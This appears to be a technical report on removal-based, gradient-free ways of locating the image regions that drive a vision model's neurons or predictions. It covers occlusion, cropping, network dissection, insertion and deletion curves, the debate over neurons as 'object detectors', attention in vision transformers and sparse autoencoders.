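# Finding the image regions that drive a neuron or a prediction without using gradients

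## What does it mean to ask which part of an image matters?

Removal-based explanation methods find which parts of an image a vision model depends on. A researcher hides part of the image, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. If the probability of "dog" drops sharply when the ears are hidden, the ears mattered to the prediction, at least in that photograph. Repeating this for many parts of the image produces a saliency map, a picture that shows how important each pixel or region is.

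The researcher can measure an output, such as a class probability, or the activity of a single component inside the model. Both kinds of experiment help catch a model that gives correct answers for bad reasons, such as one that reports a cow whenever the image contains grass. Neither needs gradients, the calculus-based quantities that many other explanation methods require and many deployed models don't provide.

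In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) fit 26 existing methods into this family. They identify the reasoning behind all of them with the method of difference, the philosopher John Stuart Mill's rule for finding causes. Under this rule, one compares two cases that differ in only one respect and attributes any difference in outcome to that respect.

### The model and its numbers

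A convolutional network processes an image with filters, which are small grids of learned weights. Each filter slides across the image, and at every position the network multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the results. The sums form a new grid, called an output channel, and the next layer's filters slide over the channels from this layer. A neuron (or unit) is one of these output channels. Its activation is the number it produces at a position, and its activation map is the whole grid of those numbers for one image.

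*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), for example, studied a network whose first convolutional layer has 96 neurons, each with a map of 55 by 55 positions. The fifth has 256 neurons with maps of 13 by 13, so each neuron there produces 169 numbers for one image. The layers after that have 4,096 neurons, which produce one number each.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then update each patch's list with information from all the other patches, an operation called attention. A neuron in a transformer has one value per patch, and these values form a grid too.

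Either kind of classifier ends by computing a class score for each category on its list, such as "goldfish" or "bus". A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The gradient of any of these numbers gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the number would change if the pixel changed by a tiny amount. Software computes it by working backwards through the network, which requires the weights and the intermediate results. Hiding a region is a much larger change, so the two methods can give different results even when both are available.

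### Black-box, forward and gradient access

Someone with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With forward access, they can also read the activations inside the network. With gradient access, they can run the backward computation as well.

Writers on AI auditing tend to divide types of access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) contrasts black-box access with white-box access, which includes weights, activations and gradients. The methods in this report require separating access to activations from access to gradients, because a system can provide the first without the second. For example, an inference engine on a phone may be able to export an intermediate layer's activations but have no code for computing gradients.

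Finding the image region that drives a neuron requires reading the neuron's activation during a forward pass. Queries to a closed service don't expose that activation, so a method that does this is not black-box, even though it uses no gradients.

Black-box access is enough to map the pixels behind an output, though a numerical output helps a great deal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model and lists access to log-probabilities separately. If a service returns only a label, the researcher has to use a crude score, such as 1 when the label stays the same and 0 when it changes.

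*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also states that black-box audits are guaranteed to give results faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This is true of a single query, because the score of an altered image is the model's actual score for that altered image. But the researcher wants to know about the original image, and inferring this from the altered one can fail. A photograph with a grey square in the middle may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the square itself may affect the model's response.

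### A score, a set of regions and a fill

Nearly all the methods can share one notation. Cut the image into regions, which may be squares, patches or superpixels (small connected groups of similar pixels that a segmentation program finds). Write D for the set of all regions and S for the ones the researcher keeps. A fill, such as grey, black, blur or noise, replaces everything outside S. Then

g(S) = the score of the image with the regions in S intact and the fill everywhere else.

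So g(D) is the score of the original image, and g(∅) is the score when only fill remains.

Covert and colleagues classify 26 methods by three choices, all of which appear in this notation: how to remove a region, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the many values of g as an importance for each region.

Instead of painting a region grey, a method can draw many replacements for the hidden pixels from a reference distribution and take g(S) to be the average of the resulting scores. Computing g(S) then requires many queries, where a query is one run of the model on one altered image.

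The choice of score needs as much care, especially for neurons. If a neuron has 169 activations on one image, we must choose whether to explain the peak of the activation map, its mean, or the value at one position. These choices can give different answers about which parts of the image matter.

The summary is needed because g has too many values to examine. Three regions allow only 2³ = 8 sets, but a coarse 7 by 7 grid allows 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion. Every practical method queries a tiny fraction of these sets, and the methods differ largely in which sets they choose.

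### Necessity and sufficiency

Two quantities come straight out of g. The necessity of a set of regions is the fall in the score when the researcher hides that set and keeps the rest:

necessity of S = g(D) − g(D without S).

Its sufficiency is the score when the researcher keeps only that set:

sufficiency of S = g(S).

It would be convenient if they always agreed. A small example shows how badly they can part.

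Suppose a neuron detects wheels, and an image has three regions: a left wheel A, a right wheel B and the sky C. The sky doesn't affect the score g, which is 10 with both wheels visible, 9 with one and 0 with none. Hiding A lowers the score from 10 to 9, so the necessity of A is 1 and A looks almost irrelevant. But if we keep only A, the score is 9, or 90% of the original, and A looks responsible for almost all of it. The same is true of B.

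Both numbers are correct. The wheels are redundant, and a test that removes one part at a time always underestimates parts that can substitute for each other. Hiding both wheels lowers the score by 10, although the drops from hiding each one alone add up to only 2.

This kind of redundancy is easy to create by accident. Suppose the score is the peak of the neuron's activation map. Hiding one wheel removes one bright spot, but the other spot keeps the peak high. If the researcher used the sum over the map instead, removing one of two equal spots would roughly halve the score.

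*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines the two ideas as yes-or-no properties with a tolerance ε. A set S is ε-sufficient if g(S) is within ε of the full score g(D). It is ε-necessary if hiding it brings the score to within ε of g(∅), the score with nothing left. This is stricter than only requiring the score to fall. With ε = 1, wheel A is sufficient because its score of 9 is within 1 of the full score of 10. It is not necessary, because hiding it leaves a score of 9 and the empty image scores 0. The pair A and B is both sufficient and necessary.

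However, if a set stays ε-sufficient whatever regions are added to it, as wheel A does, and g(D) and g(∅) differ by more than 2ε, then the set must share at least one region with every ε-necessary set. Suppose it shared none with some ε-necessary set. Hiding the necessary set would then leave the whole sufficient set visible, so the score would have to be within ε of both g(D) and g(∅), which is impossible when they differ by more than 2ε.

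To find sets with both properties, the paper minimises a weighted average of two distances, one from g(S) to the full score and the other from the score without S to the empty score. With equal weights, wheel A alone gets (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and the pair of wheels gets 0, so a search that allows two regions returns both wheels.

A region's necessity and its sufficiency have to be measured separately, because neither can be inferred from the other. In logic, if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that this doesn't hold for causes, since x can be a necessary cause of y without y being a sufficient cause of x.

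### Insertion and deletion curves

A saliency map ranks regions by importance, and we can test the ranking with two curves. The insertion curve shows the score as regions are added to an empty image, starting with the one the map ranks highest. The deletion curve shows the score as regions are removed from the full image in the same order. If the ranking is good, the score should rise early during insertion and fall early during deletion, giving a large area under the insertion curve and a small area under the deletion curve. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced both curves under these names along with RISE, their random-mask method.

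For the wheels, insertion in the order A, B, C gives the scores 0, 9, 10, 10. Each step covers a third of the horizontal axis, and the trapezoid rule averages the scores at the two ends of each step, giving 4.5, 9.5 and 10. These sum to 24, a third of which is 8, and dividing by the full score of 10 gives 0.80. The same calculation gives the other areas.

| Order | Curve | Start | After 1 region | After 2 | After 3 | Area |
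|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | insertion | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 |
| A, B, C | deletion | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| C, A, B | insertion | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0.47 |
| C, A, B | deletion | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A, C, B | insertion | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0.77 |
| A, C, B | deletion | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.77 |

Putting the sky first is the worst choice on both curves, as it should be. The order A, C, B has nearly the best possible insertion area, because one wheel is enough to bring the score to 9, but nearly the worst deletion area, because the second wheel keeps the score high until the last step. So a map that highlights only one wheel passes a test of sufficiency but fails a test of necessity.

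The numbers 0.80 and 0.47 appear twice because deleting regions in some order produces the same images as inserting them in the reverse order, only backwards. The deletion area of one order therefore equals the insertion area of its reverse. This holds only if both curves use the same fill, and in practice they often don't. In the algorithms in Petsiuk and colleagues' supplement, deletion sets a fixed number of pixels to zero at each step, while insertion starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels.

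Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for insertion but not for deletion. On a plain canvas, a classifier can mistake an inserted oval piece of the image for a balloon. A blurred canvas makes such mistakes less severe because the pieces have no sharp edges. For deletion, they found that blurring a small region did not hide enough, because a good classifier can usually fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. Researchers dispute how well the area under either curve measures faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the model used.

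### Precursors in the study of brains and people

Neuroscientists developed a version of the neuron experiment for living cells. In *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision*, Tanaka (1996) describes how his group recorded from single cells in anaesthetised monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. For each cell, they showed the monkey many three-dimensional models of animals and plants, picked the object that excited the cell most, and displayed a video image of it. A computer then simplified the image step by step while they monitored the cell. The simplest combination of features that still produced the maximal response was the cell's "critical feature". For one cell, a water bottle was reduced to a vertical ellipse with a projection pointing down.

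Another of Tanaka's cells responded best to a pear shape, with a rounded head joined to a rounded body by a smooth, concave neck. Neither the head nor the body evoked a response alone. Giving the neck sharp corners cut the response by 78%, and straightening it cut the response by 85%. Each part is necessary and none is sufficient, the reverse of the two wheels. The procedure's obvious weakness is that the answer depends on which objects the experimenters had to hand and which simplifications they thought of trying. Researchers nonetheless adapted it to artificial networks. Rohit and Chakravarthy (2011), in *A convolutional neural network model of the neural responses of inferotemporal cortex*, simulated it on a small network with 12 training images, and Zhou and colleagues cite Tanaka's work as an inspiration for simplifying the images they gave to their networks.

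The experiment on outputs has a forerunner in psychology, the "Bubbles" technique of Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in which a person judges an image seen through a mask with randomly placed, soft-edged holes called bubbles. In *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001) tested 45 students in three groups, with each group judging the identity, gender or expression of the same faces. The researchers adjusted the number of bubbles to keep people at 75% correct, which took an average of 33 bubbles for identity, 20 for gender and 15 for expression. To make the map, they added up the masks from the correct trials and divided the total at each location by the sum of all masks. A location that makes no difference has a ratio of 0.75, and higher values mark useful locations. In the finest detail, people used the eyes, mouth and chin for identity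 but only the mouth for expression. If a network's score replaces the correct answers, the ratio is essentially the average that RISE computes.

Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, tested people on shapes whose corners suggest an illusory square, and concluded that masking an image so that only fragments show could drastically change how people do the task. They also proved a limit for a simple model observer that computes a weighted sum of the pixels with some added noise. For that observer, the Bubbles map recovers the weights only where the two images it must distinguish differ, and blurs them twice by the shape of the bubble. Their point about redundant features applies to the wheels, because someone who relied on wheel A in the intact picture would use wheel B when only B was visible, and the map would mark both.

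## Which part of an image makes a given neuron fire?

The most direct way to find which part of a photograph drives a neuron is to cover one piece at a time and measure the neuron's activation. That can take thousands of runs of the network for one image. A faster method, which needs only one run, is to enlarge the neuron's activation map to the size of the photograph and assume that the cause lies where the values are high. Researchers have used both methods, and some also cut out the high-value region and run the network on it alone.

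### Covering the image with a grey square

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained an eight-layer convolutional network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. For each test photograph, they picked the neuron that responded most strongly in the fifth and last convolutional layer. They then slid a grey square across the photograph and, at each position, recorded the neuron's activation summed over its whole map, the probability of the correct class, and the network's top-ranked label.

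In the first of three photographs, a Pomeranian appears with a ball, and the chosen neuron responded to the dog's face. Covering the face with a square lowered both the neuron's activity and the probability of "pomeranian". When the square hid the face but not the ball, the network's top label became "tennis ball". In the second photograph, the neuron responded to text on the side of a car, but covering the wheel reduced the probability of the correct class the most. In the third, which contains several objects, the neuron responded to people's faces, while the classification depended on a dog.

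In two of the three photographs, the prediction depended most on a different region from the one that drove the strongest neuron. Zeiler and Fergus attribute this to the classifier's use of many neurons. A map for one neuron therefore can't replace a map of the output, even when that neuron is the most active in its layer.

Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion partly to check a different method, the deconvnet, which sends one activation backwards through the network's filters to draw the pattern that caused it. Unlike occlusion, the deconvnet needs the network's weights. When the grey square covered the structure that the deconvnet had drawn, the neuron's activity dropped sharply. They took this as confirmation that the drawings were genuine, but three photographs are thin support for that conclusion.

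They did report numbers for a related experiment, which measured how occlusion affected a whole layer at once. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part in each, for example the left eye. For each photograph they subtracted the layer's activations with the part covered from those with it visible, and kept only the sign of each difference. They compared the photographs in pairs and counted how often the signs disagreed. In the fifth layer the disagreement score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly chosen parts of the dog. Hiding the same eye therefore changed the fifth layer more consistently across dogs than hiding random parts did. In the seventh layer the gap almost disappeared, with scores of 0.068 or 0.069 for the three face parts and 0.073 for random ones.

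### Five thousand small patches

Zhou and colleagues turned occlusion into a standard procedure for any neuron. They applied it to two networks with the same architecture, one that had learned ImageNet's object categories and one, Places-CNN, that had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run 200,000 images through the network, roughly half of them scenes and half objects, and keep the K images that excite the neuron most.
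2. Make about 5,000 copies of each of these images. Each copy has one patch of random pixels, 11 by 11, in a different place. The patch moves 3 pixels at a time, so neighbouring positions overlap. (An image 224 pixels wide has room for 72 positions in each direction, or 5,184 in all.)
3. Run every copy and record how much the neuron's activation differs from its activation on the original. Laid out by patch position, these differences form a discrepancy map.
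4. Shift each discrepancy map so that the place where the neuron was most active lies at the centre, then average the shifted maps over the K images.

The discrepancy map from step 3 shows which part of one photograph the neuron depends on. The average from step 4 shows the size and shape of the neuron's receptive field, the region of an image that usually affects its response.

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes an extension of the grey square method that covers part of the image with random pixels instead of a single colour. Random pixels avoid adding a flat grey object to the scene, but they aren't neutral either, because they contain many small edges and many neurons in early layers respond to edges.

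A neuron also has a theoretical receptive field, which contains every pixel that could affect it. The architecture alone determines this field. In these networks, a first-layer filter covers 11 × 11 pixels and moves 4 pixels at a time. A pooling layer then keeps the largest value in each 3 × 3 window. A neuron after the first pooling layer can therefore depend on a square 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels wide, and every later layer widens the field. Zhou and colleagues compared these widths with the ones they measured, treating each field as a square.

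| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured, Places-CNN | Measured, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Second pooling layer | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Third convolutional layer | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Fourth convolutional layer | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Last pooling layer (pool5) | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

By pool5, the neurons of Places-CNN depended on a window 72 ± 20 pixels wide, out of a possible 195. That is about 14% of the maximum area. One likely reason is that a pixel in the middle of the 195-pixel window reaches the neuron by many more paths through the filters than a pixel at the edge.

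The measured widths could be too small. An 11 by 11 patch covers only about 2% of a 72 by 72 window. If a neuron responds to several pieces of evidence for the same thing, like the two wheels in the earlier example, hiding one barely changes its activation. A larger occluder would hide some of these pieces together but would blur the map.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation. One run of the network gives the activation of every neuron, but different neurons respond most strongly to different images. Testing even ten images for each of the 256 neurons in pool5 would take about 12.8 million runs.

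### Asking people to name what the neurons respond to

A receptive field's size and location don't show what the neuron detects, so Zhou and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to name it. For each neuron, they showed workers the 60 images that activated it most, with the activating region marked in each. A worker wrote down the theme that the regions shared, crossed out any images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple colours and lines to whole scenes. Each set included three images to which the neuron responded very negatively, and workers had to reject these before they could submit.

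A neuron's precision is the share of the 60 images that fitted the theme. About 60% of the neurons in each layer had a precision above 75%, and Zhou and colleagues analysed only those. Early layers mostly contained neurons for colours and simple elements, and later layers had more neurons for objects and scenes.

Places-CNN was trained with scene labels but no object labels, yet in pool5 the workers found 15 neurons for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps. There were already signs of this in the study's simplified scene photographs, where most of the bedrooms kept their beds. The number of neurons for each object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). Zhou and colleagues concluded that the network had learned "object detectors", though they also reported that 115 of the 256 pool5 neurons detected no object.

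### Reading the region off the activation map

Marking regions by occlusion would take too long for thousands of neurons, but positions in a convolutional network's activation map already correspond to regions of the image. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) use this correspondence for network dissection in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They analysed a version of VGG-16 that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The last of its 13 convolutional layers, conv5_3, has 512 neurons, each with a 14 by 14 activation map.

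First, they enlarge each map to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid points smoothly. Then they choose a threshold t for each neuron so that its activation exceeds t at 1% of all positions across all images. They attribute to the neuron the region where its activation exceeds t.

To name the neuron, they compare this region with the output of a separate segmentation network, which marks the pixels that belong to each of 1,825 concepts. The overlap score for a neuron and a concept is the intersection over union:

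IoU = (share of positions where the concept is present and the activation exceeds t) / (share of positions where at least one of the two holds).

The neuron gets the name of the concept with the highest score, if that score is at least 4%. The neurons in conv5_3 matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, although the training labels included airfields and runways but no airplanes.

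An IoU of 9% seems low, partly because the fixed threshold highlights only 1% of positions. If a concept covers 10% of all positions, even a neuron that is active only on that concept can't score above 10%. The score is also ambiguous unless we know how much area the concept covers. If airplanes covered 1% of all positions, an IoU of 9% would mean that about one in six of the neuron's highlighted positions lay on an airplane. If they covered 0.1%, the neuron would highlight nine-tenths of all airplane pixels, but only one in eleven highlighted positions would lie on an airplane. The segmentation network also makes mistakes, and its own mean IoU on objects is 23.4%.

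Bau and colleagues therefore also tested unit 150 as an airplane classifier on ImageNet photographs, which were not in the scene network's training data. They classified an image as an airplane whenever the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of airplanes accepted and the share of other images rejected, was 85.6%.

The shortcut's more basic weakness is that the enlarged map shows where the neuron is active, which may not be where the cause lies. Each of the 14 by 14 positions corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide, but the neuron's value there depends on a much larger window. A head may be highlighted because of the shoulders below it. Enlarging the map smooths it but doesn't show which pixels in that window matter. The only way to find out is to change the pixels. This is even more true in transformers, where attention lets every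 patch influence every other.

The threshold also highlights regions for neurons with no consistent preference, because every neuron's activation exceeds its own top-1% cutoff somewhere.

### Cropping the region and feeding it back

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, a method that generates a short description of a neuron in ordinary language. It also starts from the activation map, but then runs the network again on the region the map marks. The first step is to take crops from the images that excite the neuron most.

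The first step separates high activations from low ones with Otsu's method, a standard way of choosing a threshold. For each candidate threshold, let W_f and W_b be the shares of the map above and below it, and let μ_f and μ_b be the mean activations of those two parts. The method picks the threshold that maximises

W_b × W_f × (μ_b − μ_f)².

Suppose a map has ten positions, six with activation 0, two with 2 and two with 9. Splitting between 0 and 2 gives a between-group variance of 0.6 × 0.4 × 5.5² = 7.3. Splitting between 2 and 9 gives a larger variance, 0.8 × 0.2 × 8.5² = 11.6, so only the two positions with 9 count as high. Network dissection uses one threshold for all images, whereas this method sets a threshold for each map and will find a "high" region even in an image that the neuron hardly responds to.

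Next, the software traces the outline of each high region and draws a box around it. It then crops the largest boxes from the photograph and skips any box that overlaps too much with an earlier crop. (Bai and colleagues give the limit on this overlap as an IoU of 4, which must be a misprint, because an IoU can't exceed 1.)

The method adds the crops to the original images and runs the network on all of them. A captioning model describes the images and crops with the highest mean activation, and a language model condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then draws ten pictures for each candidate, and the network runs on these too. The method selects a description whose pictures activate the neuron strongly and resemble the images that originally activated it most.

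Bai and colleagues keep whole images in the pool because crops alone can mislead the captioner. For one neuron in the first block of layers, the crops suggested only "blue", while the whole images suggested something aquatic. They regard the second description as better, but this is debatable, because a neuron that responds to blue and one that responds to water will both be active on most photographs of the sea. Generated pictures of the sea don't separate the two either, since they are also blue. A picture of a blue wall or a muddy river would separate them, because each has only one of the two features.

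### What a crop tests and what an occluder tests

Hiding a region with an occluder tests whether it is necessary for the response, while cropping the image to that region tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results, as they do for the redundant wheels and for Tanaka's pear-shape cell. Testing that cell only with crops of single parts would lead a researcher to conclude, wrongly, that no part of the pear matters.

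Scoring a crop is also not quite the same as computing g(S), the score with region S intact and a fill everywhere else. The crop has no fill, and the software enlarges it because the network usually needs an input of fixed size. These differences change the test in several ways.

One problem with cropping is that enlarging the crop to the network's input size changes the scale of its contents. A 56-pixel crop enlarged to 224 pixels shows everything at four times its original width and height, so a neuron that prefers small faces may stop responding to a face that drove it in the original photograph. Zhou and colleagues found that some of their nine neurons for people preferred different scales. When Zeiler and Fergus resized whole images by varying amounts, small changes altered the first layer's activations dramatically and the top layer's much less. Enlargement should therefore distort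 the test most in early layers, where neurons respond to fine texture. Stretching a non-square crop into a square also changes the shapes in it.

Enlarging a crop can also inflate its score. Suppose a neuron has a 7 by 7 map and an object activates 4 of the 49 positions at a value of 10. The mean is 40/49, or about 0.8. If the image is cropped to half its width and height around the object and enlarged to the original size, the object covers 16 positions, and the mean rises to about 3.3 even if the peak stays at 10. Describe-and-Dissect ranks images by the mean, so a crop can rank above its source image just because the object takes up more of the frame.

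Pasting the region onto a plain canvas at its original size and position avoids both problems, but adds a fill and an artificial edge. Another option works for convolutional networks, where a neuron's value at one position depends only on the pixels in its theoretical receptive field. A patch of exactly that size, fed to the convolutional layers without enlargement or padding, reproduces the value exactly. For the pool5 neurons in Places-CNN, that patch is 195 pixels wide. Cropping the patch step by step, while keeping its scale unchanged, then shows how much of it the neuron's response depends on.

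### Are these neurons really object detectors?

Most of these methods use only the images that excite a neuron most. Gale, Martin and colleagues argue in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) that this makes neurons look far more selective than they are. They recorded how neurons in AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, responded to all 721,536 training images that it classified correctly.

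Unit 1199, a neuron in the first fully connected layer, seems to detect monarch butterflies almost perfectly only if you look at the images that excite it most. Of the top 60, 59 showed monarchs, a precision of 98%. Those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the dataset. The rest were spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 didn't activate the neuron at all.

A lower threshold includes more monarchs but also other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is the share of monarchs above the threshold minus the share of all other images above it. For unit 1199, the highest value was 0.82, and they report that more than 99% of the images that activated the neuron at that threshold were not monarchs. The best neuron they found by this measure reached 0.91, and they report that more than 99% of the images that activated it were also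 false alarms.

The false-alarm figures depend heavily on how rare monarchs are, since they make up only 0.17% of the images. Almost any imperfect detector of something so rare will look bad on this measure. For example, a detector that fired on every monarch and on 9% of the other images would have an informedness of 0.91. But it would fire on about 65,000 other images and only 1,241 monarchs, so 98% of its alarms would be false. With these counts, 98% is the highest share of false alarms that an informedness of 0.91 allows, so the published figure for the best neuron seems slightly too high.

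Gale and colleagues also examined neurons that network dissection had labelled as bus detectors, using a test set of 100,000 ImageNet images, 300 of them buses. The most selective neuron in the scene-classifying VGG-16 had a mean activation of 157.6 for buses and 15.2 for other images. Buses made up 53 of its top 100 images, far above the 0.3% expected by chance but well below the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required. This comparison is somewhat biased against the neurons, because Zhou and colleagues let people name any theme in the highlighted regions, while Gale and colleagues counted only images with a matching ImageNet label. A street photograph containing a bus may be labelled as some other object, and a neuron that responds to dogs in general would score badly against labels for single breeds.

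Bau and colleagues, who published a few months later, do not answer this objection directly, but some of their results bear on it. Gale and colleagues' informedness equals twice Bau and colleagues' balanced accuracy, minus one, so the airplane neuron's 85.6% is an informedness of 0.71. That is lower than the informedness of the butterfly neuron that Gale and colleagues refuse to call a detector. If the airplane neuron made errors equally often on airplanes and on other images, and airplanes made up two of ImageNet's 1,000 equally common classes, about 99% of the images it flagged would not show airplanes. The two groups measured neurons of similar quality but described them in opposite terms.

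Bau and colleagues also tested what the neurons contribute to the network by forcing selected conv5_3 neurons to output zero. They then measured how well the network could tell one kind of scene from all the others, a task on which guessing gives 50%. For ski resorts, the intact network's accuracy was 81.4%. The four neurons whose removal hurt most had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing all four lowered accuracy to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important neurons lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. Those 20 neurons were therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for recognizing ski resorts, and the pattern held on average across all 365 kinds of scene.

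This is good evidence that the network uses these neurons, but it doesn't show that "snow" or "tree" accurately describes what excites them. Gale and colleagues accept that removing selective neurons hurts recognition of the matching categories most, but their explanation is that the neurons respond to features that are merely more common in those categories. They also concede that how selective a neuron must be to count as an "object detector" is a question of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some activation threshold, the neuron should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms.

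The dispute matters when someone names a neuron based on the regions that drive it. An occlusion map of one photograph remains correct whatever the neuron is called, but finding butterflies in 59 of the top 60 images doesn't establish that the neuron will respond to the next butterfly.

### Do the top images help people predict a neuron?

Another test of these descriptions is whether people can use them. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a neuron in Inception V1, another ImageNet network. Participants then had to choose which of two new photographs also activated the neuron strongly. The study measured activation as the neuron's average over its map.

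In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with natural photographs as examples, and 82% of the time with synthetic images optimised by gradients to excite the neuron as much as possible. Without examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Accuracy improved with more examples and was only 73% with a single strongly activating photograph.

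So the photographs that occlusion and cropping methods start from carry usable information about a neuron, and collecting them requires no gradients. But the task was easy by design, because one of the two new photographs came from the very top of the neuron's activation range and the other from the very bottom. Borowski and colleagues warn that results might differ for less extreme images. Their task also has the limitation that Gale and colleagues criticize, since a butterfly that doesn't activate the butterfly neuron would never be a correct answer.

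People could also succeed without knowing which part of a photograph mattered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that knowledge with an occlusion task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and covered part of it with a 90 by 90 pixel square, filled with the average colour of the pixels it hid, trying every possible location. They kept the two versions that left the neuron most and least active. Participants saw nine example images for the neuron and had to say which version activated it more.

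Accuracy fell to 66–67% with natural photographs and other non-synthetic aids, and was about the same with synthetic images. People who saw no examples still scored 60%, perhaps because hiding the main object usually matters more than hiding a patch of sky. The examples therefore added only 6 or 7 percentage points. The two lead authors, who had designed the task, did about as well as the crowd workers.

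In one condition, Zimmermann and colleagues used an occlusion search to find the patch of each example photograph whose removal lowered the activation most, then blurred everything else. People who saw these blurred photographs were no more accurate than people who saw the plain ones.

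## Why can a neuron fire in one place because of something in another?

In a convolutional network, something outside the highlighted area may cause a neuron's high activation, but it must be inside the neuron's receptive field. A vision transformer has no such limit, because its attention layers can move information from any patch to any other.

### How attention moves the evidence

An attention layer updates the list of numbers for each patch by adding a weighted mixture of information from all the patches:

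new x_i = x_i + Σ_j a_ij V x_j.

Here x_i is the list for patch i, V is a learned matrix, and a_ij is the weight that patch i gives to patch j. The weights for each patch add up to one, and the layer computes them from the contents of the patches. (Real layers compute several of these mixtures in parallel.)

Suppose a photograph has three patches: a floor, some spilled pills and a face. A neuron in the next layer responds to a quantity that is 10 at the pill patch and zero at the other two. If the floor patch gives the pill patch a weight of 0.8 and the pill patch gives itself a weight of 0.3, the neuron's activation is 8 on the floor and 3 on the pills. The activation map is brightest on the floor, but painting the pills grey would reduce both activations to zero.

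Painting the floor grey has a less predictable effect, because the weights depend on what the patches contain. The grey patch's weight on the pills might stay at 0.8, leaving the activation at 8, or drop to 0.1, cutting the activation to 1.

Some background patches lose much of their own content in this process. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that a small share of patches, mostly in uniform areas of the background, had much larger activations than the rest. They trained simple classifiers to read information from one patch at a time. The unusual patches revealed less about their own position and pixels than ordinary patches did, but more about the category of the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses patches with little information of their own to store information about the whole image. When they gave the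 network a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image, the unusual patches disappeared. (A token is one of the lists of numbers that a transformer processes, and each patch has one.)

A neuron that responds to this stored information can therefore fire on a patch of blank wall because of an object on the other side of the photograph.

Many vision transformers also have a class token, an extra token that collects information from the whole image for the final prediction. An activation at the class token has no position in the image, so there is no activation map to enlarge to the size of the image.

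### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

Many researchers now study latents instead of raw neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A latent is one entry in the output of a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. If h is the vector at one patch, the autoencoder computes

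z = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d)) and ĥ = W_d z − b_h,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the matrices W and vectors b are learned. The vector z contains the latents and is much longer than h. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises differences between h and its reconstruction ĥ. The second penalises the sum of the latents' sizes, so that most latents are zero on any given patch.

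*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to turn vectors of 768 numbers into 8,192 latents. One latent responded mainly to the windows of commercial airliners and another to the struts between a biplane's wings. Training an autoencoder requires gradients of the autoencoder only, so forward access to the vision model is enough. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the training data are activation vectors from randomly chosen patches, shifted to have a mean of zero and scaled to the same length.

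A latent depends on how well the autoencoder fits the model. Sharma's autoencoder reproduced 99.8% of the variance in the activations. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, got much worse results on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. In six of the eight layers they list, the reconstruction error was larger than the activation vector, so a reconstruction of all zeros would have been closer.

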